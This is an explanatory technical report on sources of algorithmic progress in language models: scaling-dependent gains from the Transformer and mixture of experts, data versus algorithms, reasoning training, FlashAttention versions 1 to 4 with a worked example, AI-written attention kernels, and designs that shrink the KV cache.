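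That is probably too low for newer designs. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage*. They found that a sparse model's advantage over a dense one, which uses all its parameters for every token, grows with compute. They predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP for a model activating about 3% of its experts. To check, they trained a sparse model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute.

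### Rebuilding the gain up to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023, and combined the results.

| Source of the gain | Compute multiplier | Jump size (natural logarithm) | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer scaled by the older advice | 352× | 5.9 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's rebalancing of parameters and data | 3.7× | 1.3 | 16% |
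| Scale-invariant improvements, with mixture of experts at 2× | 2.6× | 1.0 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 8.1 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain is equivalent to about 2.1× a year since 2012, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate 2.8× a year. Their total of 22,000× is 6.5 times larger. Better data, better tokenisers, many smaller inventions and errors in the extrapolation could each explain some of the difference.

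A larger gain from mixture of experts could also close much of the gap. Replacing the assumed 2× with the 7× that Tian and colleagues found would raise the total to about 11,800×. But Gundlach and colleagues leave out the newer ways of scaling up the number of experts because they came after 2023, so the 11,800× figure is an upper-end calculation rather than a correction.

The 72% for the Transformer is much higher than an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues. In their preprint, they put its gain at about 7×, which is 20% of the logarithmic total and equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite the published version as giving 60×, which would be about 41%, and they estimate 77× themselves at 2017 compute levels. Part of the disagreement is about which compute scale to use, since a 77× gain at 2017 levels can become a gain of hundreds of times at 2023 levels.

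### How progress can continue when nobody invents anything

Suppose researchers had invented nothing after the modern Transformer with mixture of experts, and developers only trained larger versions of it. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1× a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at that pace, the new models' efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by 63% a year. Relative to a dense Transformer, it would stay at 2×, so measured progress would be zero.

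Both figures are correct for the same series of models. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the reference algorithm, and a high rate relative to an old one doesn't mean that researchers are still finding improvements. The formula Ho and colleagues preferred keeps the scaling exponents constant, so if newer models have steeper scaling curves, the extra gain will tend to appear as progress over time.

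The reconstruction also implies that small developers have gained much less than large ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the MIT estimate of total algorithmic progress is only about 20×, less than the 32× that hardware would gain in ten years if its efficiency doubled every two years.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) contains a related calculation based on figures from the first version of the MIT paper. If compute grows as it did historically, efficiency improves 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency improves 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain still comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, so progress at fixed compute would be far slower with the Transformer as the starting point.

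### How far the small experiments reach

By the 6ND rule, the largest Transformer in the scaling runs took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train and the largest LSTM about 10¹⁷. The extrapolation to 2023 therefore covers roughly five orders of magnitude, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls heroic. The starting models are also very weak, since a loss of 5.3 means they typically give the correct token a probability of 0.5%.

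Small errors in the slopes have large effects over such a distance. If the gap between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, and the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total falls to 485× (about 1.8× a year) or rises to 35,860× (about 2.6× a year). A cruder test that changes the exponents without requiring the curves to match the experiments gives totals from 17× to 2.16 million×. Gundlach and colleagues have also revised the total itself. Their abstract on the ICML 2026 conference site still gives 6,930×, about twice the revised figure.

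The statistical fits are tight, so most of the uncertainty comes from how the models were set up and trained. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might give the LSTM a steeper curve. The MIT group tried some obvious alternatives, but LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one, and adding dropout, a common safeguard against memorising the training data, raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5 in a test. On the other hand, all the models trained on passages of only 128 tokens. Longer passages would probably favour the Transformer, since an LSTM has to fit more text into the same memory.

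Evidence from outside the study is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier work that found steeper scaling for Transformers in speech modelling, but also several studies in which changing the architecture or optimiser barely affected the scaling exponent. Another group put the Transformer's advantage at 20× to 50× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, somewhat below the MIT extrapolation. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute seems reasonably secure within the range of the experiments, but the figure of 352× is much less secure because nobody has trained an LSTM with close to 10²² FLOP.

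The claim that the smaller inventions stay small at larger scales is also open to doubt. A commenter in a discussion of *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025) noted that a public project to speed up GPT-2 training gained more than 10× from similar changes on a model with 124 million parameters, compared with a little over 3× in the MIT ablations.

### Is most of it better data?

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of text, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that such gains are a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all the difference to more data and to data that resembles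 the tasks used to test models, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. The two largest data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, which came mostly from AI laboratories as far as Millidge could tell.

Millidge offered this as a judgement from experience and proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data, at equal compute. Patel and Han (2026) later ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different text. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced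 it by a factor of 3.7.

Patel and Han also report that the newest recipe and newest data together gained 1.57× a year relative to the 2019 pair, or about 15× over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains, 12.0× and 3.7×, would give 44×, which overstates the combined gain threefold. Multiplying the MIT ablations similarly overstates their combined gain. Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Both results can hold, since effects that add in benchmark points don't have to multiply when converted into compute.

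The experiment is good evidence that data mattered more at small scales and on these benchmarks, but it can't show whether the same is true of the largest models. Patel and Han point out that many model improvements matter mainly because they keep large training runs stable or let them use more chips, benefits that a 10¹⁹ FLOP run hardly tests. They also expect careful data selection to matter less for larger models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good.

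In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when compute was low. But it beat all five filtered versions, including one that kept only 2.1% of the text, when models had at least 330 million parameters and made enough passes over the data. Large models even benefited from extra documents with their words in random order.

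Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to the full archive of 240 trillion tokens and estimate that training without a filter could become the best option at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is more than 10,000 times what Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 Claude models, so filtering probably still helps today's developers, though less than it helps those training small models. The result also provides little evidence about the effect of adding new data, such as worked solutions written by experts, which filtering cannot create.

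Dwarkesh Patel offers a different argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Patel thinks this is because competitors can copy data by training on a model's answers, but can't see the model's architecture or training tricks. This argument is suggestive at best, because developers also publish many of their methods and hire each other's staff, which would let competitors catch up quickly even if algorithms were the main source of progress.

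The two explanations conflict much less when loss and capability are considered separately. The 22,000× gain that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain is in predicting Wikipedia and newspaper text. Synthetic exam questions would do little for that, but they could greatly improve benchmark scores. One of the MIT paper's co-authors made a similar point in the discussion of Millidge's article, saying that the study measures efficiency by loss and does not claim that data fills the remaining gap or explains gains in capability. Ho, who thinks both explanations are important, notes that capabilities kept improving over a recent year in which training compute grew little. Better data explains that more easily than improvements that help only at a larger scale.

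### Reasoning training as a single large gain

The MIT reconstruction stops in 2023, before one of the largest changes in how developers train language models. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step before answering. Ho and Berg (*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, 2025) estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's models, read off the compute that would correspond to o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

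On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the estimated gain was about 9×. On this and two mathematics benchmarks, early reasoning models mostly gained around 10×, though the estimates for Anthropic's models ranged from 1× to 100×. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute. Ho and Berg conclude that on some benchmarks the improvement was as large as the gain from the Transformer. The MIT estimates support that comparison at very small scales, where the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9×, but not at the scale of 2023.

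About half of the gain came from letting the model think longer when it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times more tokens with extended thinking than without it. Roughly a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, benefited most.

The Anthropic estimates rest on a guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. Later figures from Kaplan, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), fit that guess. The two models have almost the same pretraining loss but score 130 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The gap is larger at OpenAI, where GPT-4o and o3 also have nearly equal losses but score 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to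 reinforcement learning.

The gain from reasoning training may also depend on scale. Reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers if the model sometimes produces them, and Forethought cites studies in which small models stopped improving much earlier than large ones. But nobody has published measurements of the gain at several levels of compute, as exist for the Transformer, so the 10× may not carry over to much larger or smaller models.

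## How does FlashAttention work, and how much time does it save?

The Transformer architecture and Chinchilla's rebalancing of parameters and data save FLOP, whereas FlashAttention, a faster attention kernel, saves time and slightly increases the FLOP count. Dao, Fu and colleagues showed in *FlashAttention* (2022) that a chip computing attention in the usual way spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory, and they rearranged the calculation to move far fewer. By the time the third version came out in 2024, most libraries for training and running Transformers used the method, according to its developers' blog post, *FlashAttention-3*.

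### The attention formula and its memory traffic

For each token, the attention step computes three lists of d numbers: a query, a key and a value. With n tokens, these lists form three tables, Q, K and V, with n rows each. The output is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

The product QKᵀ combines every query with every key to give an n × n table of scores that measure how relevant one token is to another. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the lists. The softmax then turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total. Multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of the value lists. A layer does this in several "heads" in parallel, and d is usually 64 or 128 in each. In language models, a causal mask hides the scores for later tokens, so about half of the table is unnecessary.

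Without the mask, the two multiplications take 4n²d FLOP per head, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the arithmetic. It also quadruples the size of the table of scores. For 32,768 tokens and d = 128, at two bytes per number, Q, K and V each take up 8.4 MB per head and the table takes up 2.1 GB per head.

A table of that size fits only in the chip's large memory, which is slow compared with its processors. Nvidia's A100, the chip that Dao and colleagues used, has 40 to 80 GB of this memory, which can transfer 1.5 to 2 TB per second. Each of the chip's 108 processors also has 192 KB of fast memory next to it. That is only about 20 MB in total, but it can transfer an estimated 19 TB per second.

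The standard method computes the scores and writes them to the large memory, reads them back to compute the softmax, writes out the weights, and reads those back to multiply them by V. A full n × n table therefore moves between the chip and its large memory four times, and in training the program also has to keep the weights for later.

This traffic limits speed when the chip does too little arithmetic per byte moved. An A100 can do up to 312 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit matrix multiplication and move 2 TB per second to or from memory, so it has to do about 156 FLOP per byte to stay busy. A computation that does less is memory-bound, meaning that its running time depends on the traffic rather than on the speed of arithmetic. Computing one score takes 2d FLOP, or 128 when d is 64, and the score occupies two bytes, so this multiplication does only 64 FLOP for each byte it writes. The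 softmax does far fewer, so both steps are memory-bound.

### Computing the softmax in pieces

FlashAttention never writes the n × n table to the large memory. It divides the table into tiles that fit in the fast memory and finishes all the work on one tile before starting the next. This is difficult because each weight depends on the total for its whole row, which the kernel can't compute until it has processed every tile. Exponentials can also be too large for the chip's number formats (e¹⁰⁰ overflows a 32-bit number), so programs first subtract the largest score in a row from every score in that row, and the kernel can't find that largest score in advance either.

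The solution is to keep a running maximum m, a running sum ℓ and a running output o for each query, and to correct them whenever a larger score appears. In the order that the second version uses, the kernel works as follows:

1. Load a block of queries, typically 64 or 128, into the fast memory. For each query, set m to minus infinity and ℓ and o to zero.
2. Load a block of keys and their values, and compute the scores s for this tile.
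3. Set m_new to the larger of m and the largest score in the tile. Then update the sum and the output:

   ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) × ℓ + Σ e^(s − m_new)

   o_new = e^(m − m_new) × o + Σ e^(s − m_new) × v

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining blocks of keys. Then divide o by ℓ and write the result to the large memory.

In this example, one query has four keys, with scores 1 and 3 in the first tile and 4 and 2 in the second. To keep the example short, the values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40 rather than lists.

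In the first tile the maximum is 3, so the exponentials are e⁻² = 0.135 and e⁰ = 1. Their sum is 1.135, and the output so far is 0.135 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 21.35. The second tile contains a larger score, 4, which becomes the new maximum. The sum and output from the first tile are now too large by a factor of e, so the kernel multiplies both by e^(3 − 4) = 0.368 before adding the new terms.

| Stage | m | ℓ | o |
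|---|---|---|---|
| After the first tile | 3 | 1.135 | 21.35 |
| First tile after correction | 4 | 0.418 | 7.86 |
| Added by the second tile | 4 | 1.135 | 35.41 |
| After the second tile | 4 | 1.553 | 43.27 |

The result is 43.27 / 1.553 = 27.86. The ordinary softmax over all four scores gives weights of 0.032, 0.237, 0.644 and 0.087, and the same average of 27.86.

In training, the standard method saves the table of attention weights for the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the model's parameters. FlashAttention saves only the output and the softmax statistics for each row, then recomputes the attention weights tile by tile during the backward pass. This adds arithmetic, but recomputing the weights in fast memory takes less time than reading them from slow memory.

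Dao and colleagues tested FlashAttention on the attention step of GPT-2 medium, a language model from 2019, with 1,024 tokens on an A100 GPU. FlashAttention did 13% more FLOP than the standard method, but it cut memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB. The total time for the forward and backward passes fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, a 5.7-fold speedup.

FlashAttention is exact, because it evaluates the same formula as standard attention and differs only in rounding. GPT-2 models trained with it reached the same loss as models trained with standard code. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the second and third versions had 1.7 times less rounding error than standard attention in 16-bit arithmetic, because they keep intermediate results in 32 bits.

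With FlashAttention, the memory that attention occupies grows in proportion to n, but the arithmetic and the memory traffic still grow with n², as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out. Standard attention moves on the order of nd + n² numbers, and FlashAttention moves on the order of n²d²/M, where M is how many numbers the fast memory holds. With d = 64 and M of about 50,000, d²/M is roughly one twelfth, which is close to the ninefold reduction in the experiment. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every size of fast memory. The first version therefore made most of the possible saving in traffic, and later versions gained mainly by keeping the processors busier.

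### Versions 2 to 4

Dao (2023) found in *FlashAttention-2* that the first version reached only 25% to 40% of the A100's peak speed, while well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80% to 90%. One reason was that the A100 does matrix multiplication 16 times faster than other arithmetic, so even a few other operations take a lot of time. Dao removed some of them, for example by dividing by ℓ only once at the end of a row. The first version also gave each head of each text to a single processor. When texts are long, a batch contains few of them, so many of the 108 processors were idle. The second version splits each text among several processors. It was about twice as fast as the first and reached up to 73% of the peak.

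The same code reached only 35% of peak speed on Nvidia's next chip, the H100. That chip can load data, multiply matrices and compute exponentials at the same time, but the code mostly did these one after another. In the third version, Shah and colleagues assigned some groups of threads to loading data and others to arithmetic. They also made two groups alternate, so that one computes its softmax while the other multiplies matrices. In a test at about 8,000 tokens, the full design ran at 661 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second), and removing one or the other of two main changes reduced this to 570 or 582. The best result was 740 TFLOP/s, or 75% of the peak. *AutoKernel* (2026) reports 840 TFLOP/s for the third version, or 85%. An 8-bit mode was even faster but had larger rounding errors.

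Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, multiplies matrices more than twice as fast as the H100, but each of its processors computes exponentials no faster. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculate in *FlashAttention-4* that for a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys with d = 128, the multiplications and the exponentials now take 1,024 clock cycles each. In the backward pass, traffic to the fast memory takes longer than the multiplications.

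They therefore compute 10% to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial, on arithmetic units that would otherwise be mostly idle. The polynomial's error is negligible compared with the rounding error of the 16-bit format. They also skip the correction for a new maximum (the second row in the example above) unless the old results are too large by a factor of more than 256. The final division still gives the right answer because the kernel keeps track of the scale it used.

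| Version | Chip | Tokens | Baseline | Speed-up of the attention step | Best utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | A100 | 1,024 | Standard attention | 5.7×, both passes | 30–50%, forward pass |
| 2 (2023) | A100 | 512 to 16,000 | Version 1 | 1.7× to 3.0× | 73% |
| 3 (2024) | H100 | 512 to 16,000 | Version 2 | 1.5× to 2.0× forward, 1.5× to 1.75× backward | 75% |
| 4 (2026) | B200 | 1,000 to 32,000 | Nvidia's cuDNN library, version 9.13 | 1.1× to 1.3×, forward pass | 71% |
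| 4 (2026) | B200 | 1,000 to 32,000 | Kernel in the Triton language | 2.1× to 2.7×, forward pass | 71% |

The fourth version has not been compared directly with the third, which does not run on the B200. The fourth version's lead over Nvidia's cuDNN library was short-lived. Nvidia adopted many of the same techniques, and Zadouri and colleagues report that newer versions of cuDNN perform about as well.

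### From the attention step to the whole training run

FlashAttention speeds up only the attention step, not the feed-forward steps or the rest of training, so the whole run gains much less than the attention step does (an instance of Amdahl's law). Dao and colleagues used it to train GPT-2 medium on eight A100s in 6.9 days, which was 1.7× faster than Nvidia's optimised Megatron-LM code (11.5 days) and 3× faster than the widely used Hugging Face code (21 days). They also trained BERT-large, an older language model, on 512-token texts in 17.4 minutes, compared with 20.0 minutes for Nvidia's record-setting code.

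Dao's 2023 paper shows most clearly how the gain depends on sequence length. It reports training speeds in TFLOP/s per A100 for two GPT-style models.

| Parameters and text length | Without FlashAttention | Version 1 | Version 2 | Gain from version 1 | Further gain from version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 2,000 tokens | 142 | 189 | 196 | 1.33× | 1.04× |
| 2.7 billion, 2,000 tokens | 149 | 189 | 205 | 1.27× | 1.08× |
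| 1.3 billion, 8,000 tokens | 72 | 170 | 220 | 2.36× | 1.29× |
| 2.7 billion, 8,000 tokens | 80 | 175 | 225 | 2.19× | 1.29× |

Doubling the speed of attention shortened training by only a few percent at 2,000 tokens, because attention was by then a small part of the work. The absolute speeds at 8,000 tokens are overstated because Dao follows a convention that counts the half of the score table that the causal mask removes. This doesn't affect the ratios within a row.

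The papers on the third and fourth versions report speeds only for the attention step, so the gain for a whole training run on an H100 or B200 is unknown. The benchmarks are also a poor guide to how long a model takes to write long answers, because it generates them one token at a time, and reading the KV cache (the stored keys and values of earlier tokens) often limits its speed.

A kernel like FlashAttention can lead to better models without reducing the FLOP count, because it makes training on longer texts practical. Measurements of speed don't capture this indirect benefit. Dao and colleagues used FlashAttention to train GPT-2 small on texts of 4,000 tokens in 3.6 days, while Megatron-LM needed 4.7 days for texts of 1,000 tokens. The longer texts reduced the loss from about 2.90 to 2.86. In a blog post, the developers say FlashAttention contributed to the growth in context length from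 2,000–4,000 tokens to 128,000 or even a million.

### One large gain, then maintenance

A forecaster who multiplied the gains from the four versions would overstate the total speed-up. The largest speed-ups reported for the first three are 7.6×, 3× and 2×, which multiply to about 46×, but Shah and colleagues found the third version 3 to 16 times faster than standard attention when they compared the two directly on an H100. The product is too high because the 2× is relative to code that ran at 35% utilisation on a chip it was not written for, and because the best cases occur at different settings.

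Utilisation has barely changed since 2023. The best attention speed rose from 230 TFLOP/s for FlashAttention-2 on an A100 to 1,613 for FlashAttention-4 on a B200, a factor of 7.0, while the chips' peak speed rose from 312 to 2,250 TFLOP/s, a factor of 7.2. So nearly all of the speedup came from hardware, and the new kernels made it possible to use it. A forecast that extrapolates peak chip speed and assumes constant utilisation already includes this work, so adding FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 as algorithmic progress would count them twice.

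The first version, by contrast, made attention several times faster on a chip that already existed. Together, the first and second versions made whole training runs 1.4 to 3.1 times faster in Dao's tests. No kernel can repeat those gains starting from 71% utilisation, because even a perfect one would be only 1.4 times faster at the same arithmetic.

### Kernels written by AI systems

Attention kernels are now also used to test whether AI can improve the software it runs on. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Nvidia in which a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an attention kernel for the B200 for seven days without human intervention. The agent had access to Nvidia's documentation and the source code of FlashAttention-4. It tried more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions.

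With a causal mask and 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the final kernel's forward pass was 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, but only 0.4% to 3.5% faster than a recent version of cuDNN. Without the mask, it was not clearly faster or slower than either on shorter texts. The best speed was 1,668 TFLOP/s, about 74% of the peak.

Progress came in jumps separated by plateaus. Chen and colleagues measured three changes separately. The change with the largest effect made the kernel 8.1% faster without the mask and 1.6% faster with it. It removed a check for whether the running output needed correcting, because always computing the correction factor took less time than checking whether it was needed.

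*Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from an agent that people guided with short questions, such as whether a measured improvement was just noise. Averaged over a wide range of settings, its kernels were 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4. On cases taken from production use, they were only 1.10 times as fast as FlashAttention-4, so much of the higher average probably comes from settings for which FlashAttention-4's developers had not tuned it. FlashAttention-4 is also not always the strongest baseline, since *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that it is generally slower than cuDNN on longer sequences.

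Human guidance made a large difference. An earlier, fully autonomous agent built by Oliaro and colleagues got stuck at half the speed of FlashAttention-3, even though it had more specialised tools. The guided agent, which received a human message about once every 71 actions, reached 1.13 times FlashAttention-3's speed on the same task.

Engineers also achieve gains of around 10% on this kernel. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) improved on FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average, although its forward pass with a causal mask was 1.5% slower. If attention takes a third of the time in a training run, making it 10% faster shortens the run by about 3%.

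AI systems have achieved larger speedups on kernels that experts have tuned less. Nvidia's agent made one alternative to standard attention run up to 4.1 times faster than it does in an existing expert-written library, and achieved speedups of 1.1× to 1.6× over reference kernels for three other operations. In a 2026 contest for AI-generated kernels, the entry described in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) ran a mixture-of-experts step 1.71 times as fast as the baseline.

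AI could also shorten the wait for good kernels on new chips. According to Oliaro and colleagues, expert teams still need months to write a leading kernel for each new generation of chips. Meanwhile, developers may have to use code that runs at half the speed the chip allows, as FlashAttention-2 did on the H100. An AI agent that did this work in days would bring the gain forward by months, but it would not raise the maximum speed eventually reached.

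## How do other attention designs make long contexts cheaper?

FlashAttention helps much less with generating an answer than with training or processing a prompt. Other designs change the attention step itself, so that the chip stores, reads or calculates less.

### The size of the KV cache

The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the program keeps them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. But the chip has to score each new token's query against every key, so it reads the whole cache again each time.

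*Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) explained why this is so slow. In training, the whole text is known in advance, so one reading of the keys and values serves many queries, but in generation it serves only one. Each two-byte number in the cache then takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is 1 FLOP per byte, while an A100 needs about 156 to reach its peak speed. Serving many users together lets them share each reading of the model's parameters, but each user's cache must still be read separately.

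The cache occupies

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for keys and values. A model with 80 layers and 64 heads of dimension 128, storing 16-bit numbers, needs 2.6 MB per token. For a text of 131,072 tokens that is about 344 GB, more than four A100s can hold, for a single user. With 8 key-value heads instead of 64, the cache falls to 43 GB. Reading 43 GB at 2 TB per second takes 21 milliseconds, so an A100 could still write fewer than 50 tokens per second.

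### Sharing and compressing keys and values

Shazeer's remedy was multi-query attention, in which every head keeps its own queries but all heads share one set of keys and values. This divides the size of the cache by the number of heads. In a translation model with eight heads, the time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds on Google's TPU chips, while the loss rose from 1.424 to 1.439. In a language model, perplexity (e to the power of the loss, here per word) rose from 29.9 to 30.2. Models that saved memory by using fewer or narrower heads did worse, at 30.9 to 31.2. Multi-query attention hardly changed training time.

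Multi-query attention can also make training unstable. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) trained several such models from scratch, and all diverged when further trained on tasks with long inputs. Their compromise, grouped-query attention, divides the heads into groups, and the heads in each group share one set of keys and values. They converted an existing Google model, T5 XXL, by averaging the keys and values within each group and then training the model for 5% as many steps as its original training.

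| Model | Time per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| T5 XXL, full attention | 1.51 s | 47.2 |
| T5 XXL, grouped-query, 8 groups | 0.28 s | 47.1 |
| T5 XXL, multi-query | 0.24 s | 46.6 |
| T5 Large, full attention | 0.37 s | 46.0 |

Using eight groups made the model 5.4 times as fast and lowered its score by a tenth of a point. The score covers summarisation, translation and question answering. Ainslie and colleagues warn that the standard measure of summary quality is flawed, so such a small difference means little. The larger model with shared keys and values was faster and scored higher than the smaller one with full attention.

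*Towards Economical Inference* (2025) attributes both designs' loss of quality to the parameters they remove. That can't be the whole explanation, because Shazeer widened the feed-forward steps to keep the parameter count equal and still found a small loss.

The Chinese company DeepSeek took another route with multi-head latent attention, which it introduced in its V2 model. Instead of sharing keys and values between heads, the model compresses them into one short list of numbers, called a latent vector. If h is the list of numbers for a token, the model computes and stores

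c = W_down × h,

and each head's key and value are then k = W_K × c and v = W_V × c. Training adjusts all three tables of parameters, so the model learns which information to keep. The program doesn't even have to rebuild the keys. Since q · (W_K × c) equals (W_Kᵀ × q) · c, it can transform the query once and compare it directly with the cached vectors. Token positions would interfere with this shortcut, so the model stores them in a small separate key that all heads share.

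*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, which uses latent attention, needs 70 KB of cache per token, compared with 327 KB for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which both use grouped-query attention. At 70 KB per token, a text of 131,072 tokens would take 9 GB. The models also differ in depth and width, so the ratios don't measure the effect of the attention design alone. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the quality of latent attention as comparable to that of full attention. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) says grouped-query attention falls short of that standard, but the shortfall was tiny in the T5 tests, so the smaller cache is the stronger reason to use latent attention.

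### PagedAttention

A server can waste much of its memory even when the cache is compact. The simplest program reserves one continuous block of memory for the longest text a user might send. In the example with 8 key-value heads, it reserves 43 GB per request, but a 2,000-token conversation fills only 0.66 GB.

PagedAttention, which came out in 2023 with the open-source serving program vLLM, manages the cache the way an operating system manages a computer's memory. It divides the cache into small blocks of, for example, 16 tokens, assigns a new block only when the last one is full, and keeps a table of where each block is. The blocks can be anywhere in memory, and each request wastes at most part of its last block. The model computes the same attention as before, so quality doesn't change. More requests fit on a chip, so each read of the parameters serves more of them. This method can't yield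 further gains once almost no memory is wasted.

Requests that begin with the same text can also share blocks. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), which describes how to serve a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, explains that this works because keys and values never change once computed. Prices reflect the saving. In the model's announcement, Kimi (2026) lists a price of $3.00 per million input tokens, but $0.30 per million for tokens already in the cache, and reports that more than 90% of the input in coding work comes from the cache. At exactly 90%, the average price would be $0.57 per million input tokens.

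### Attending to only part of the text

With a sliding window, each token attends only to the last few hundred or thousand tokens. If the window is w tokens long, the arithmetic for a text of n tokens grows with n × w instead of n², and the cache stops growing at w tokens. Shazeer tested a window of 32 tokens in the translation model, which halved the time per generated token and raised the loss only from 1.424 to 1.427. However, the output was only 128 tokens long, and the model could still attend to the whole source sentence.

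Each windowed layer can pass information on by another w tokens, but in practice information travels much less far than the number of layers would allow. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that recomputing only the last w tokens, instead of w tokens for each layer, restores the state of the windowed layers with negligible loss of quality. A model with windows alone would therefore struggle to find a detail from hundreds of pages earlier, so newer models combine windows with some way of reaching the whole text.

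DeepSeek Sparse Attention learns which distant tokens to read. As *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the method, a small component called the indexer first gives every earlier entry s a score for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σ w(t, h) × max(0, q(t, h) · k(s)).

The sum runs over the indexer's own heads h, and q, k and w are short queries, keys and weights that it uses only for scoring. The model then computes ordinary attention over a fixed number of entries with the highest scores, so the main attention's computation per token stops growing with the length of the text. The indexer still scans every entry, so the total arithmetic for a text still grows with n², but each of the indexer's comparisons takes much less arithmetic than one in the main attention.

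DeepSeek's V4 models, from 2026, also shorten the list of entries. Some layers merge the keys and values of every few tokens into one entry and apply the sparse selection to the merged entries. Others merge many more tokens into each entry and read all the merged entries. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 layers of the smaller model, V4-Flash, select 512 entries each, and 20 layers read a cache compressed 128 to 1. With a million tokens of text, those 20 layers read about 7,800 entries each. Every layer also keeps recent tokens uncompressed in a sliding window.

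At a context of a million tokens, the larger V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per token and 10% of the cache of DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, which already used sparse attention. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of the FLOP per token and 7% of the cache. The V4 cache is about 2% of the size of the cache for a common form of grouped-query attention with 8 key-value heads, though nearly a factor of two of this reduction comes from storing most numbers in 8 bits instead of 16.

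DeepSeek went further in September 2026 with V4.1-Flash, which lets several layers share one cache and often one selection of entries. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes three ways to shrink a cache (smaller entries, fewer entries per text, and fewer layers with their own entries) and notes that their savings multiply. The cache now grows by 890 bytes per token, a quarter of the figure for V4-Flash and 1/437 of the figure for DeepSeek's first model. Storing the main entries in 4 bits accounts for nearly half of the latest reduction. When the context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens, the compute for each generated token rises by only a quarter, counting a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one.

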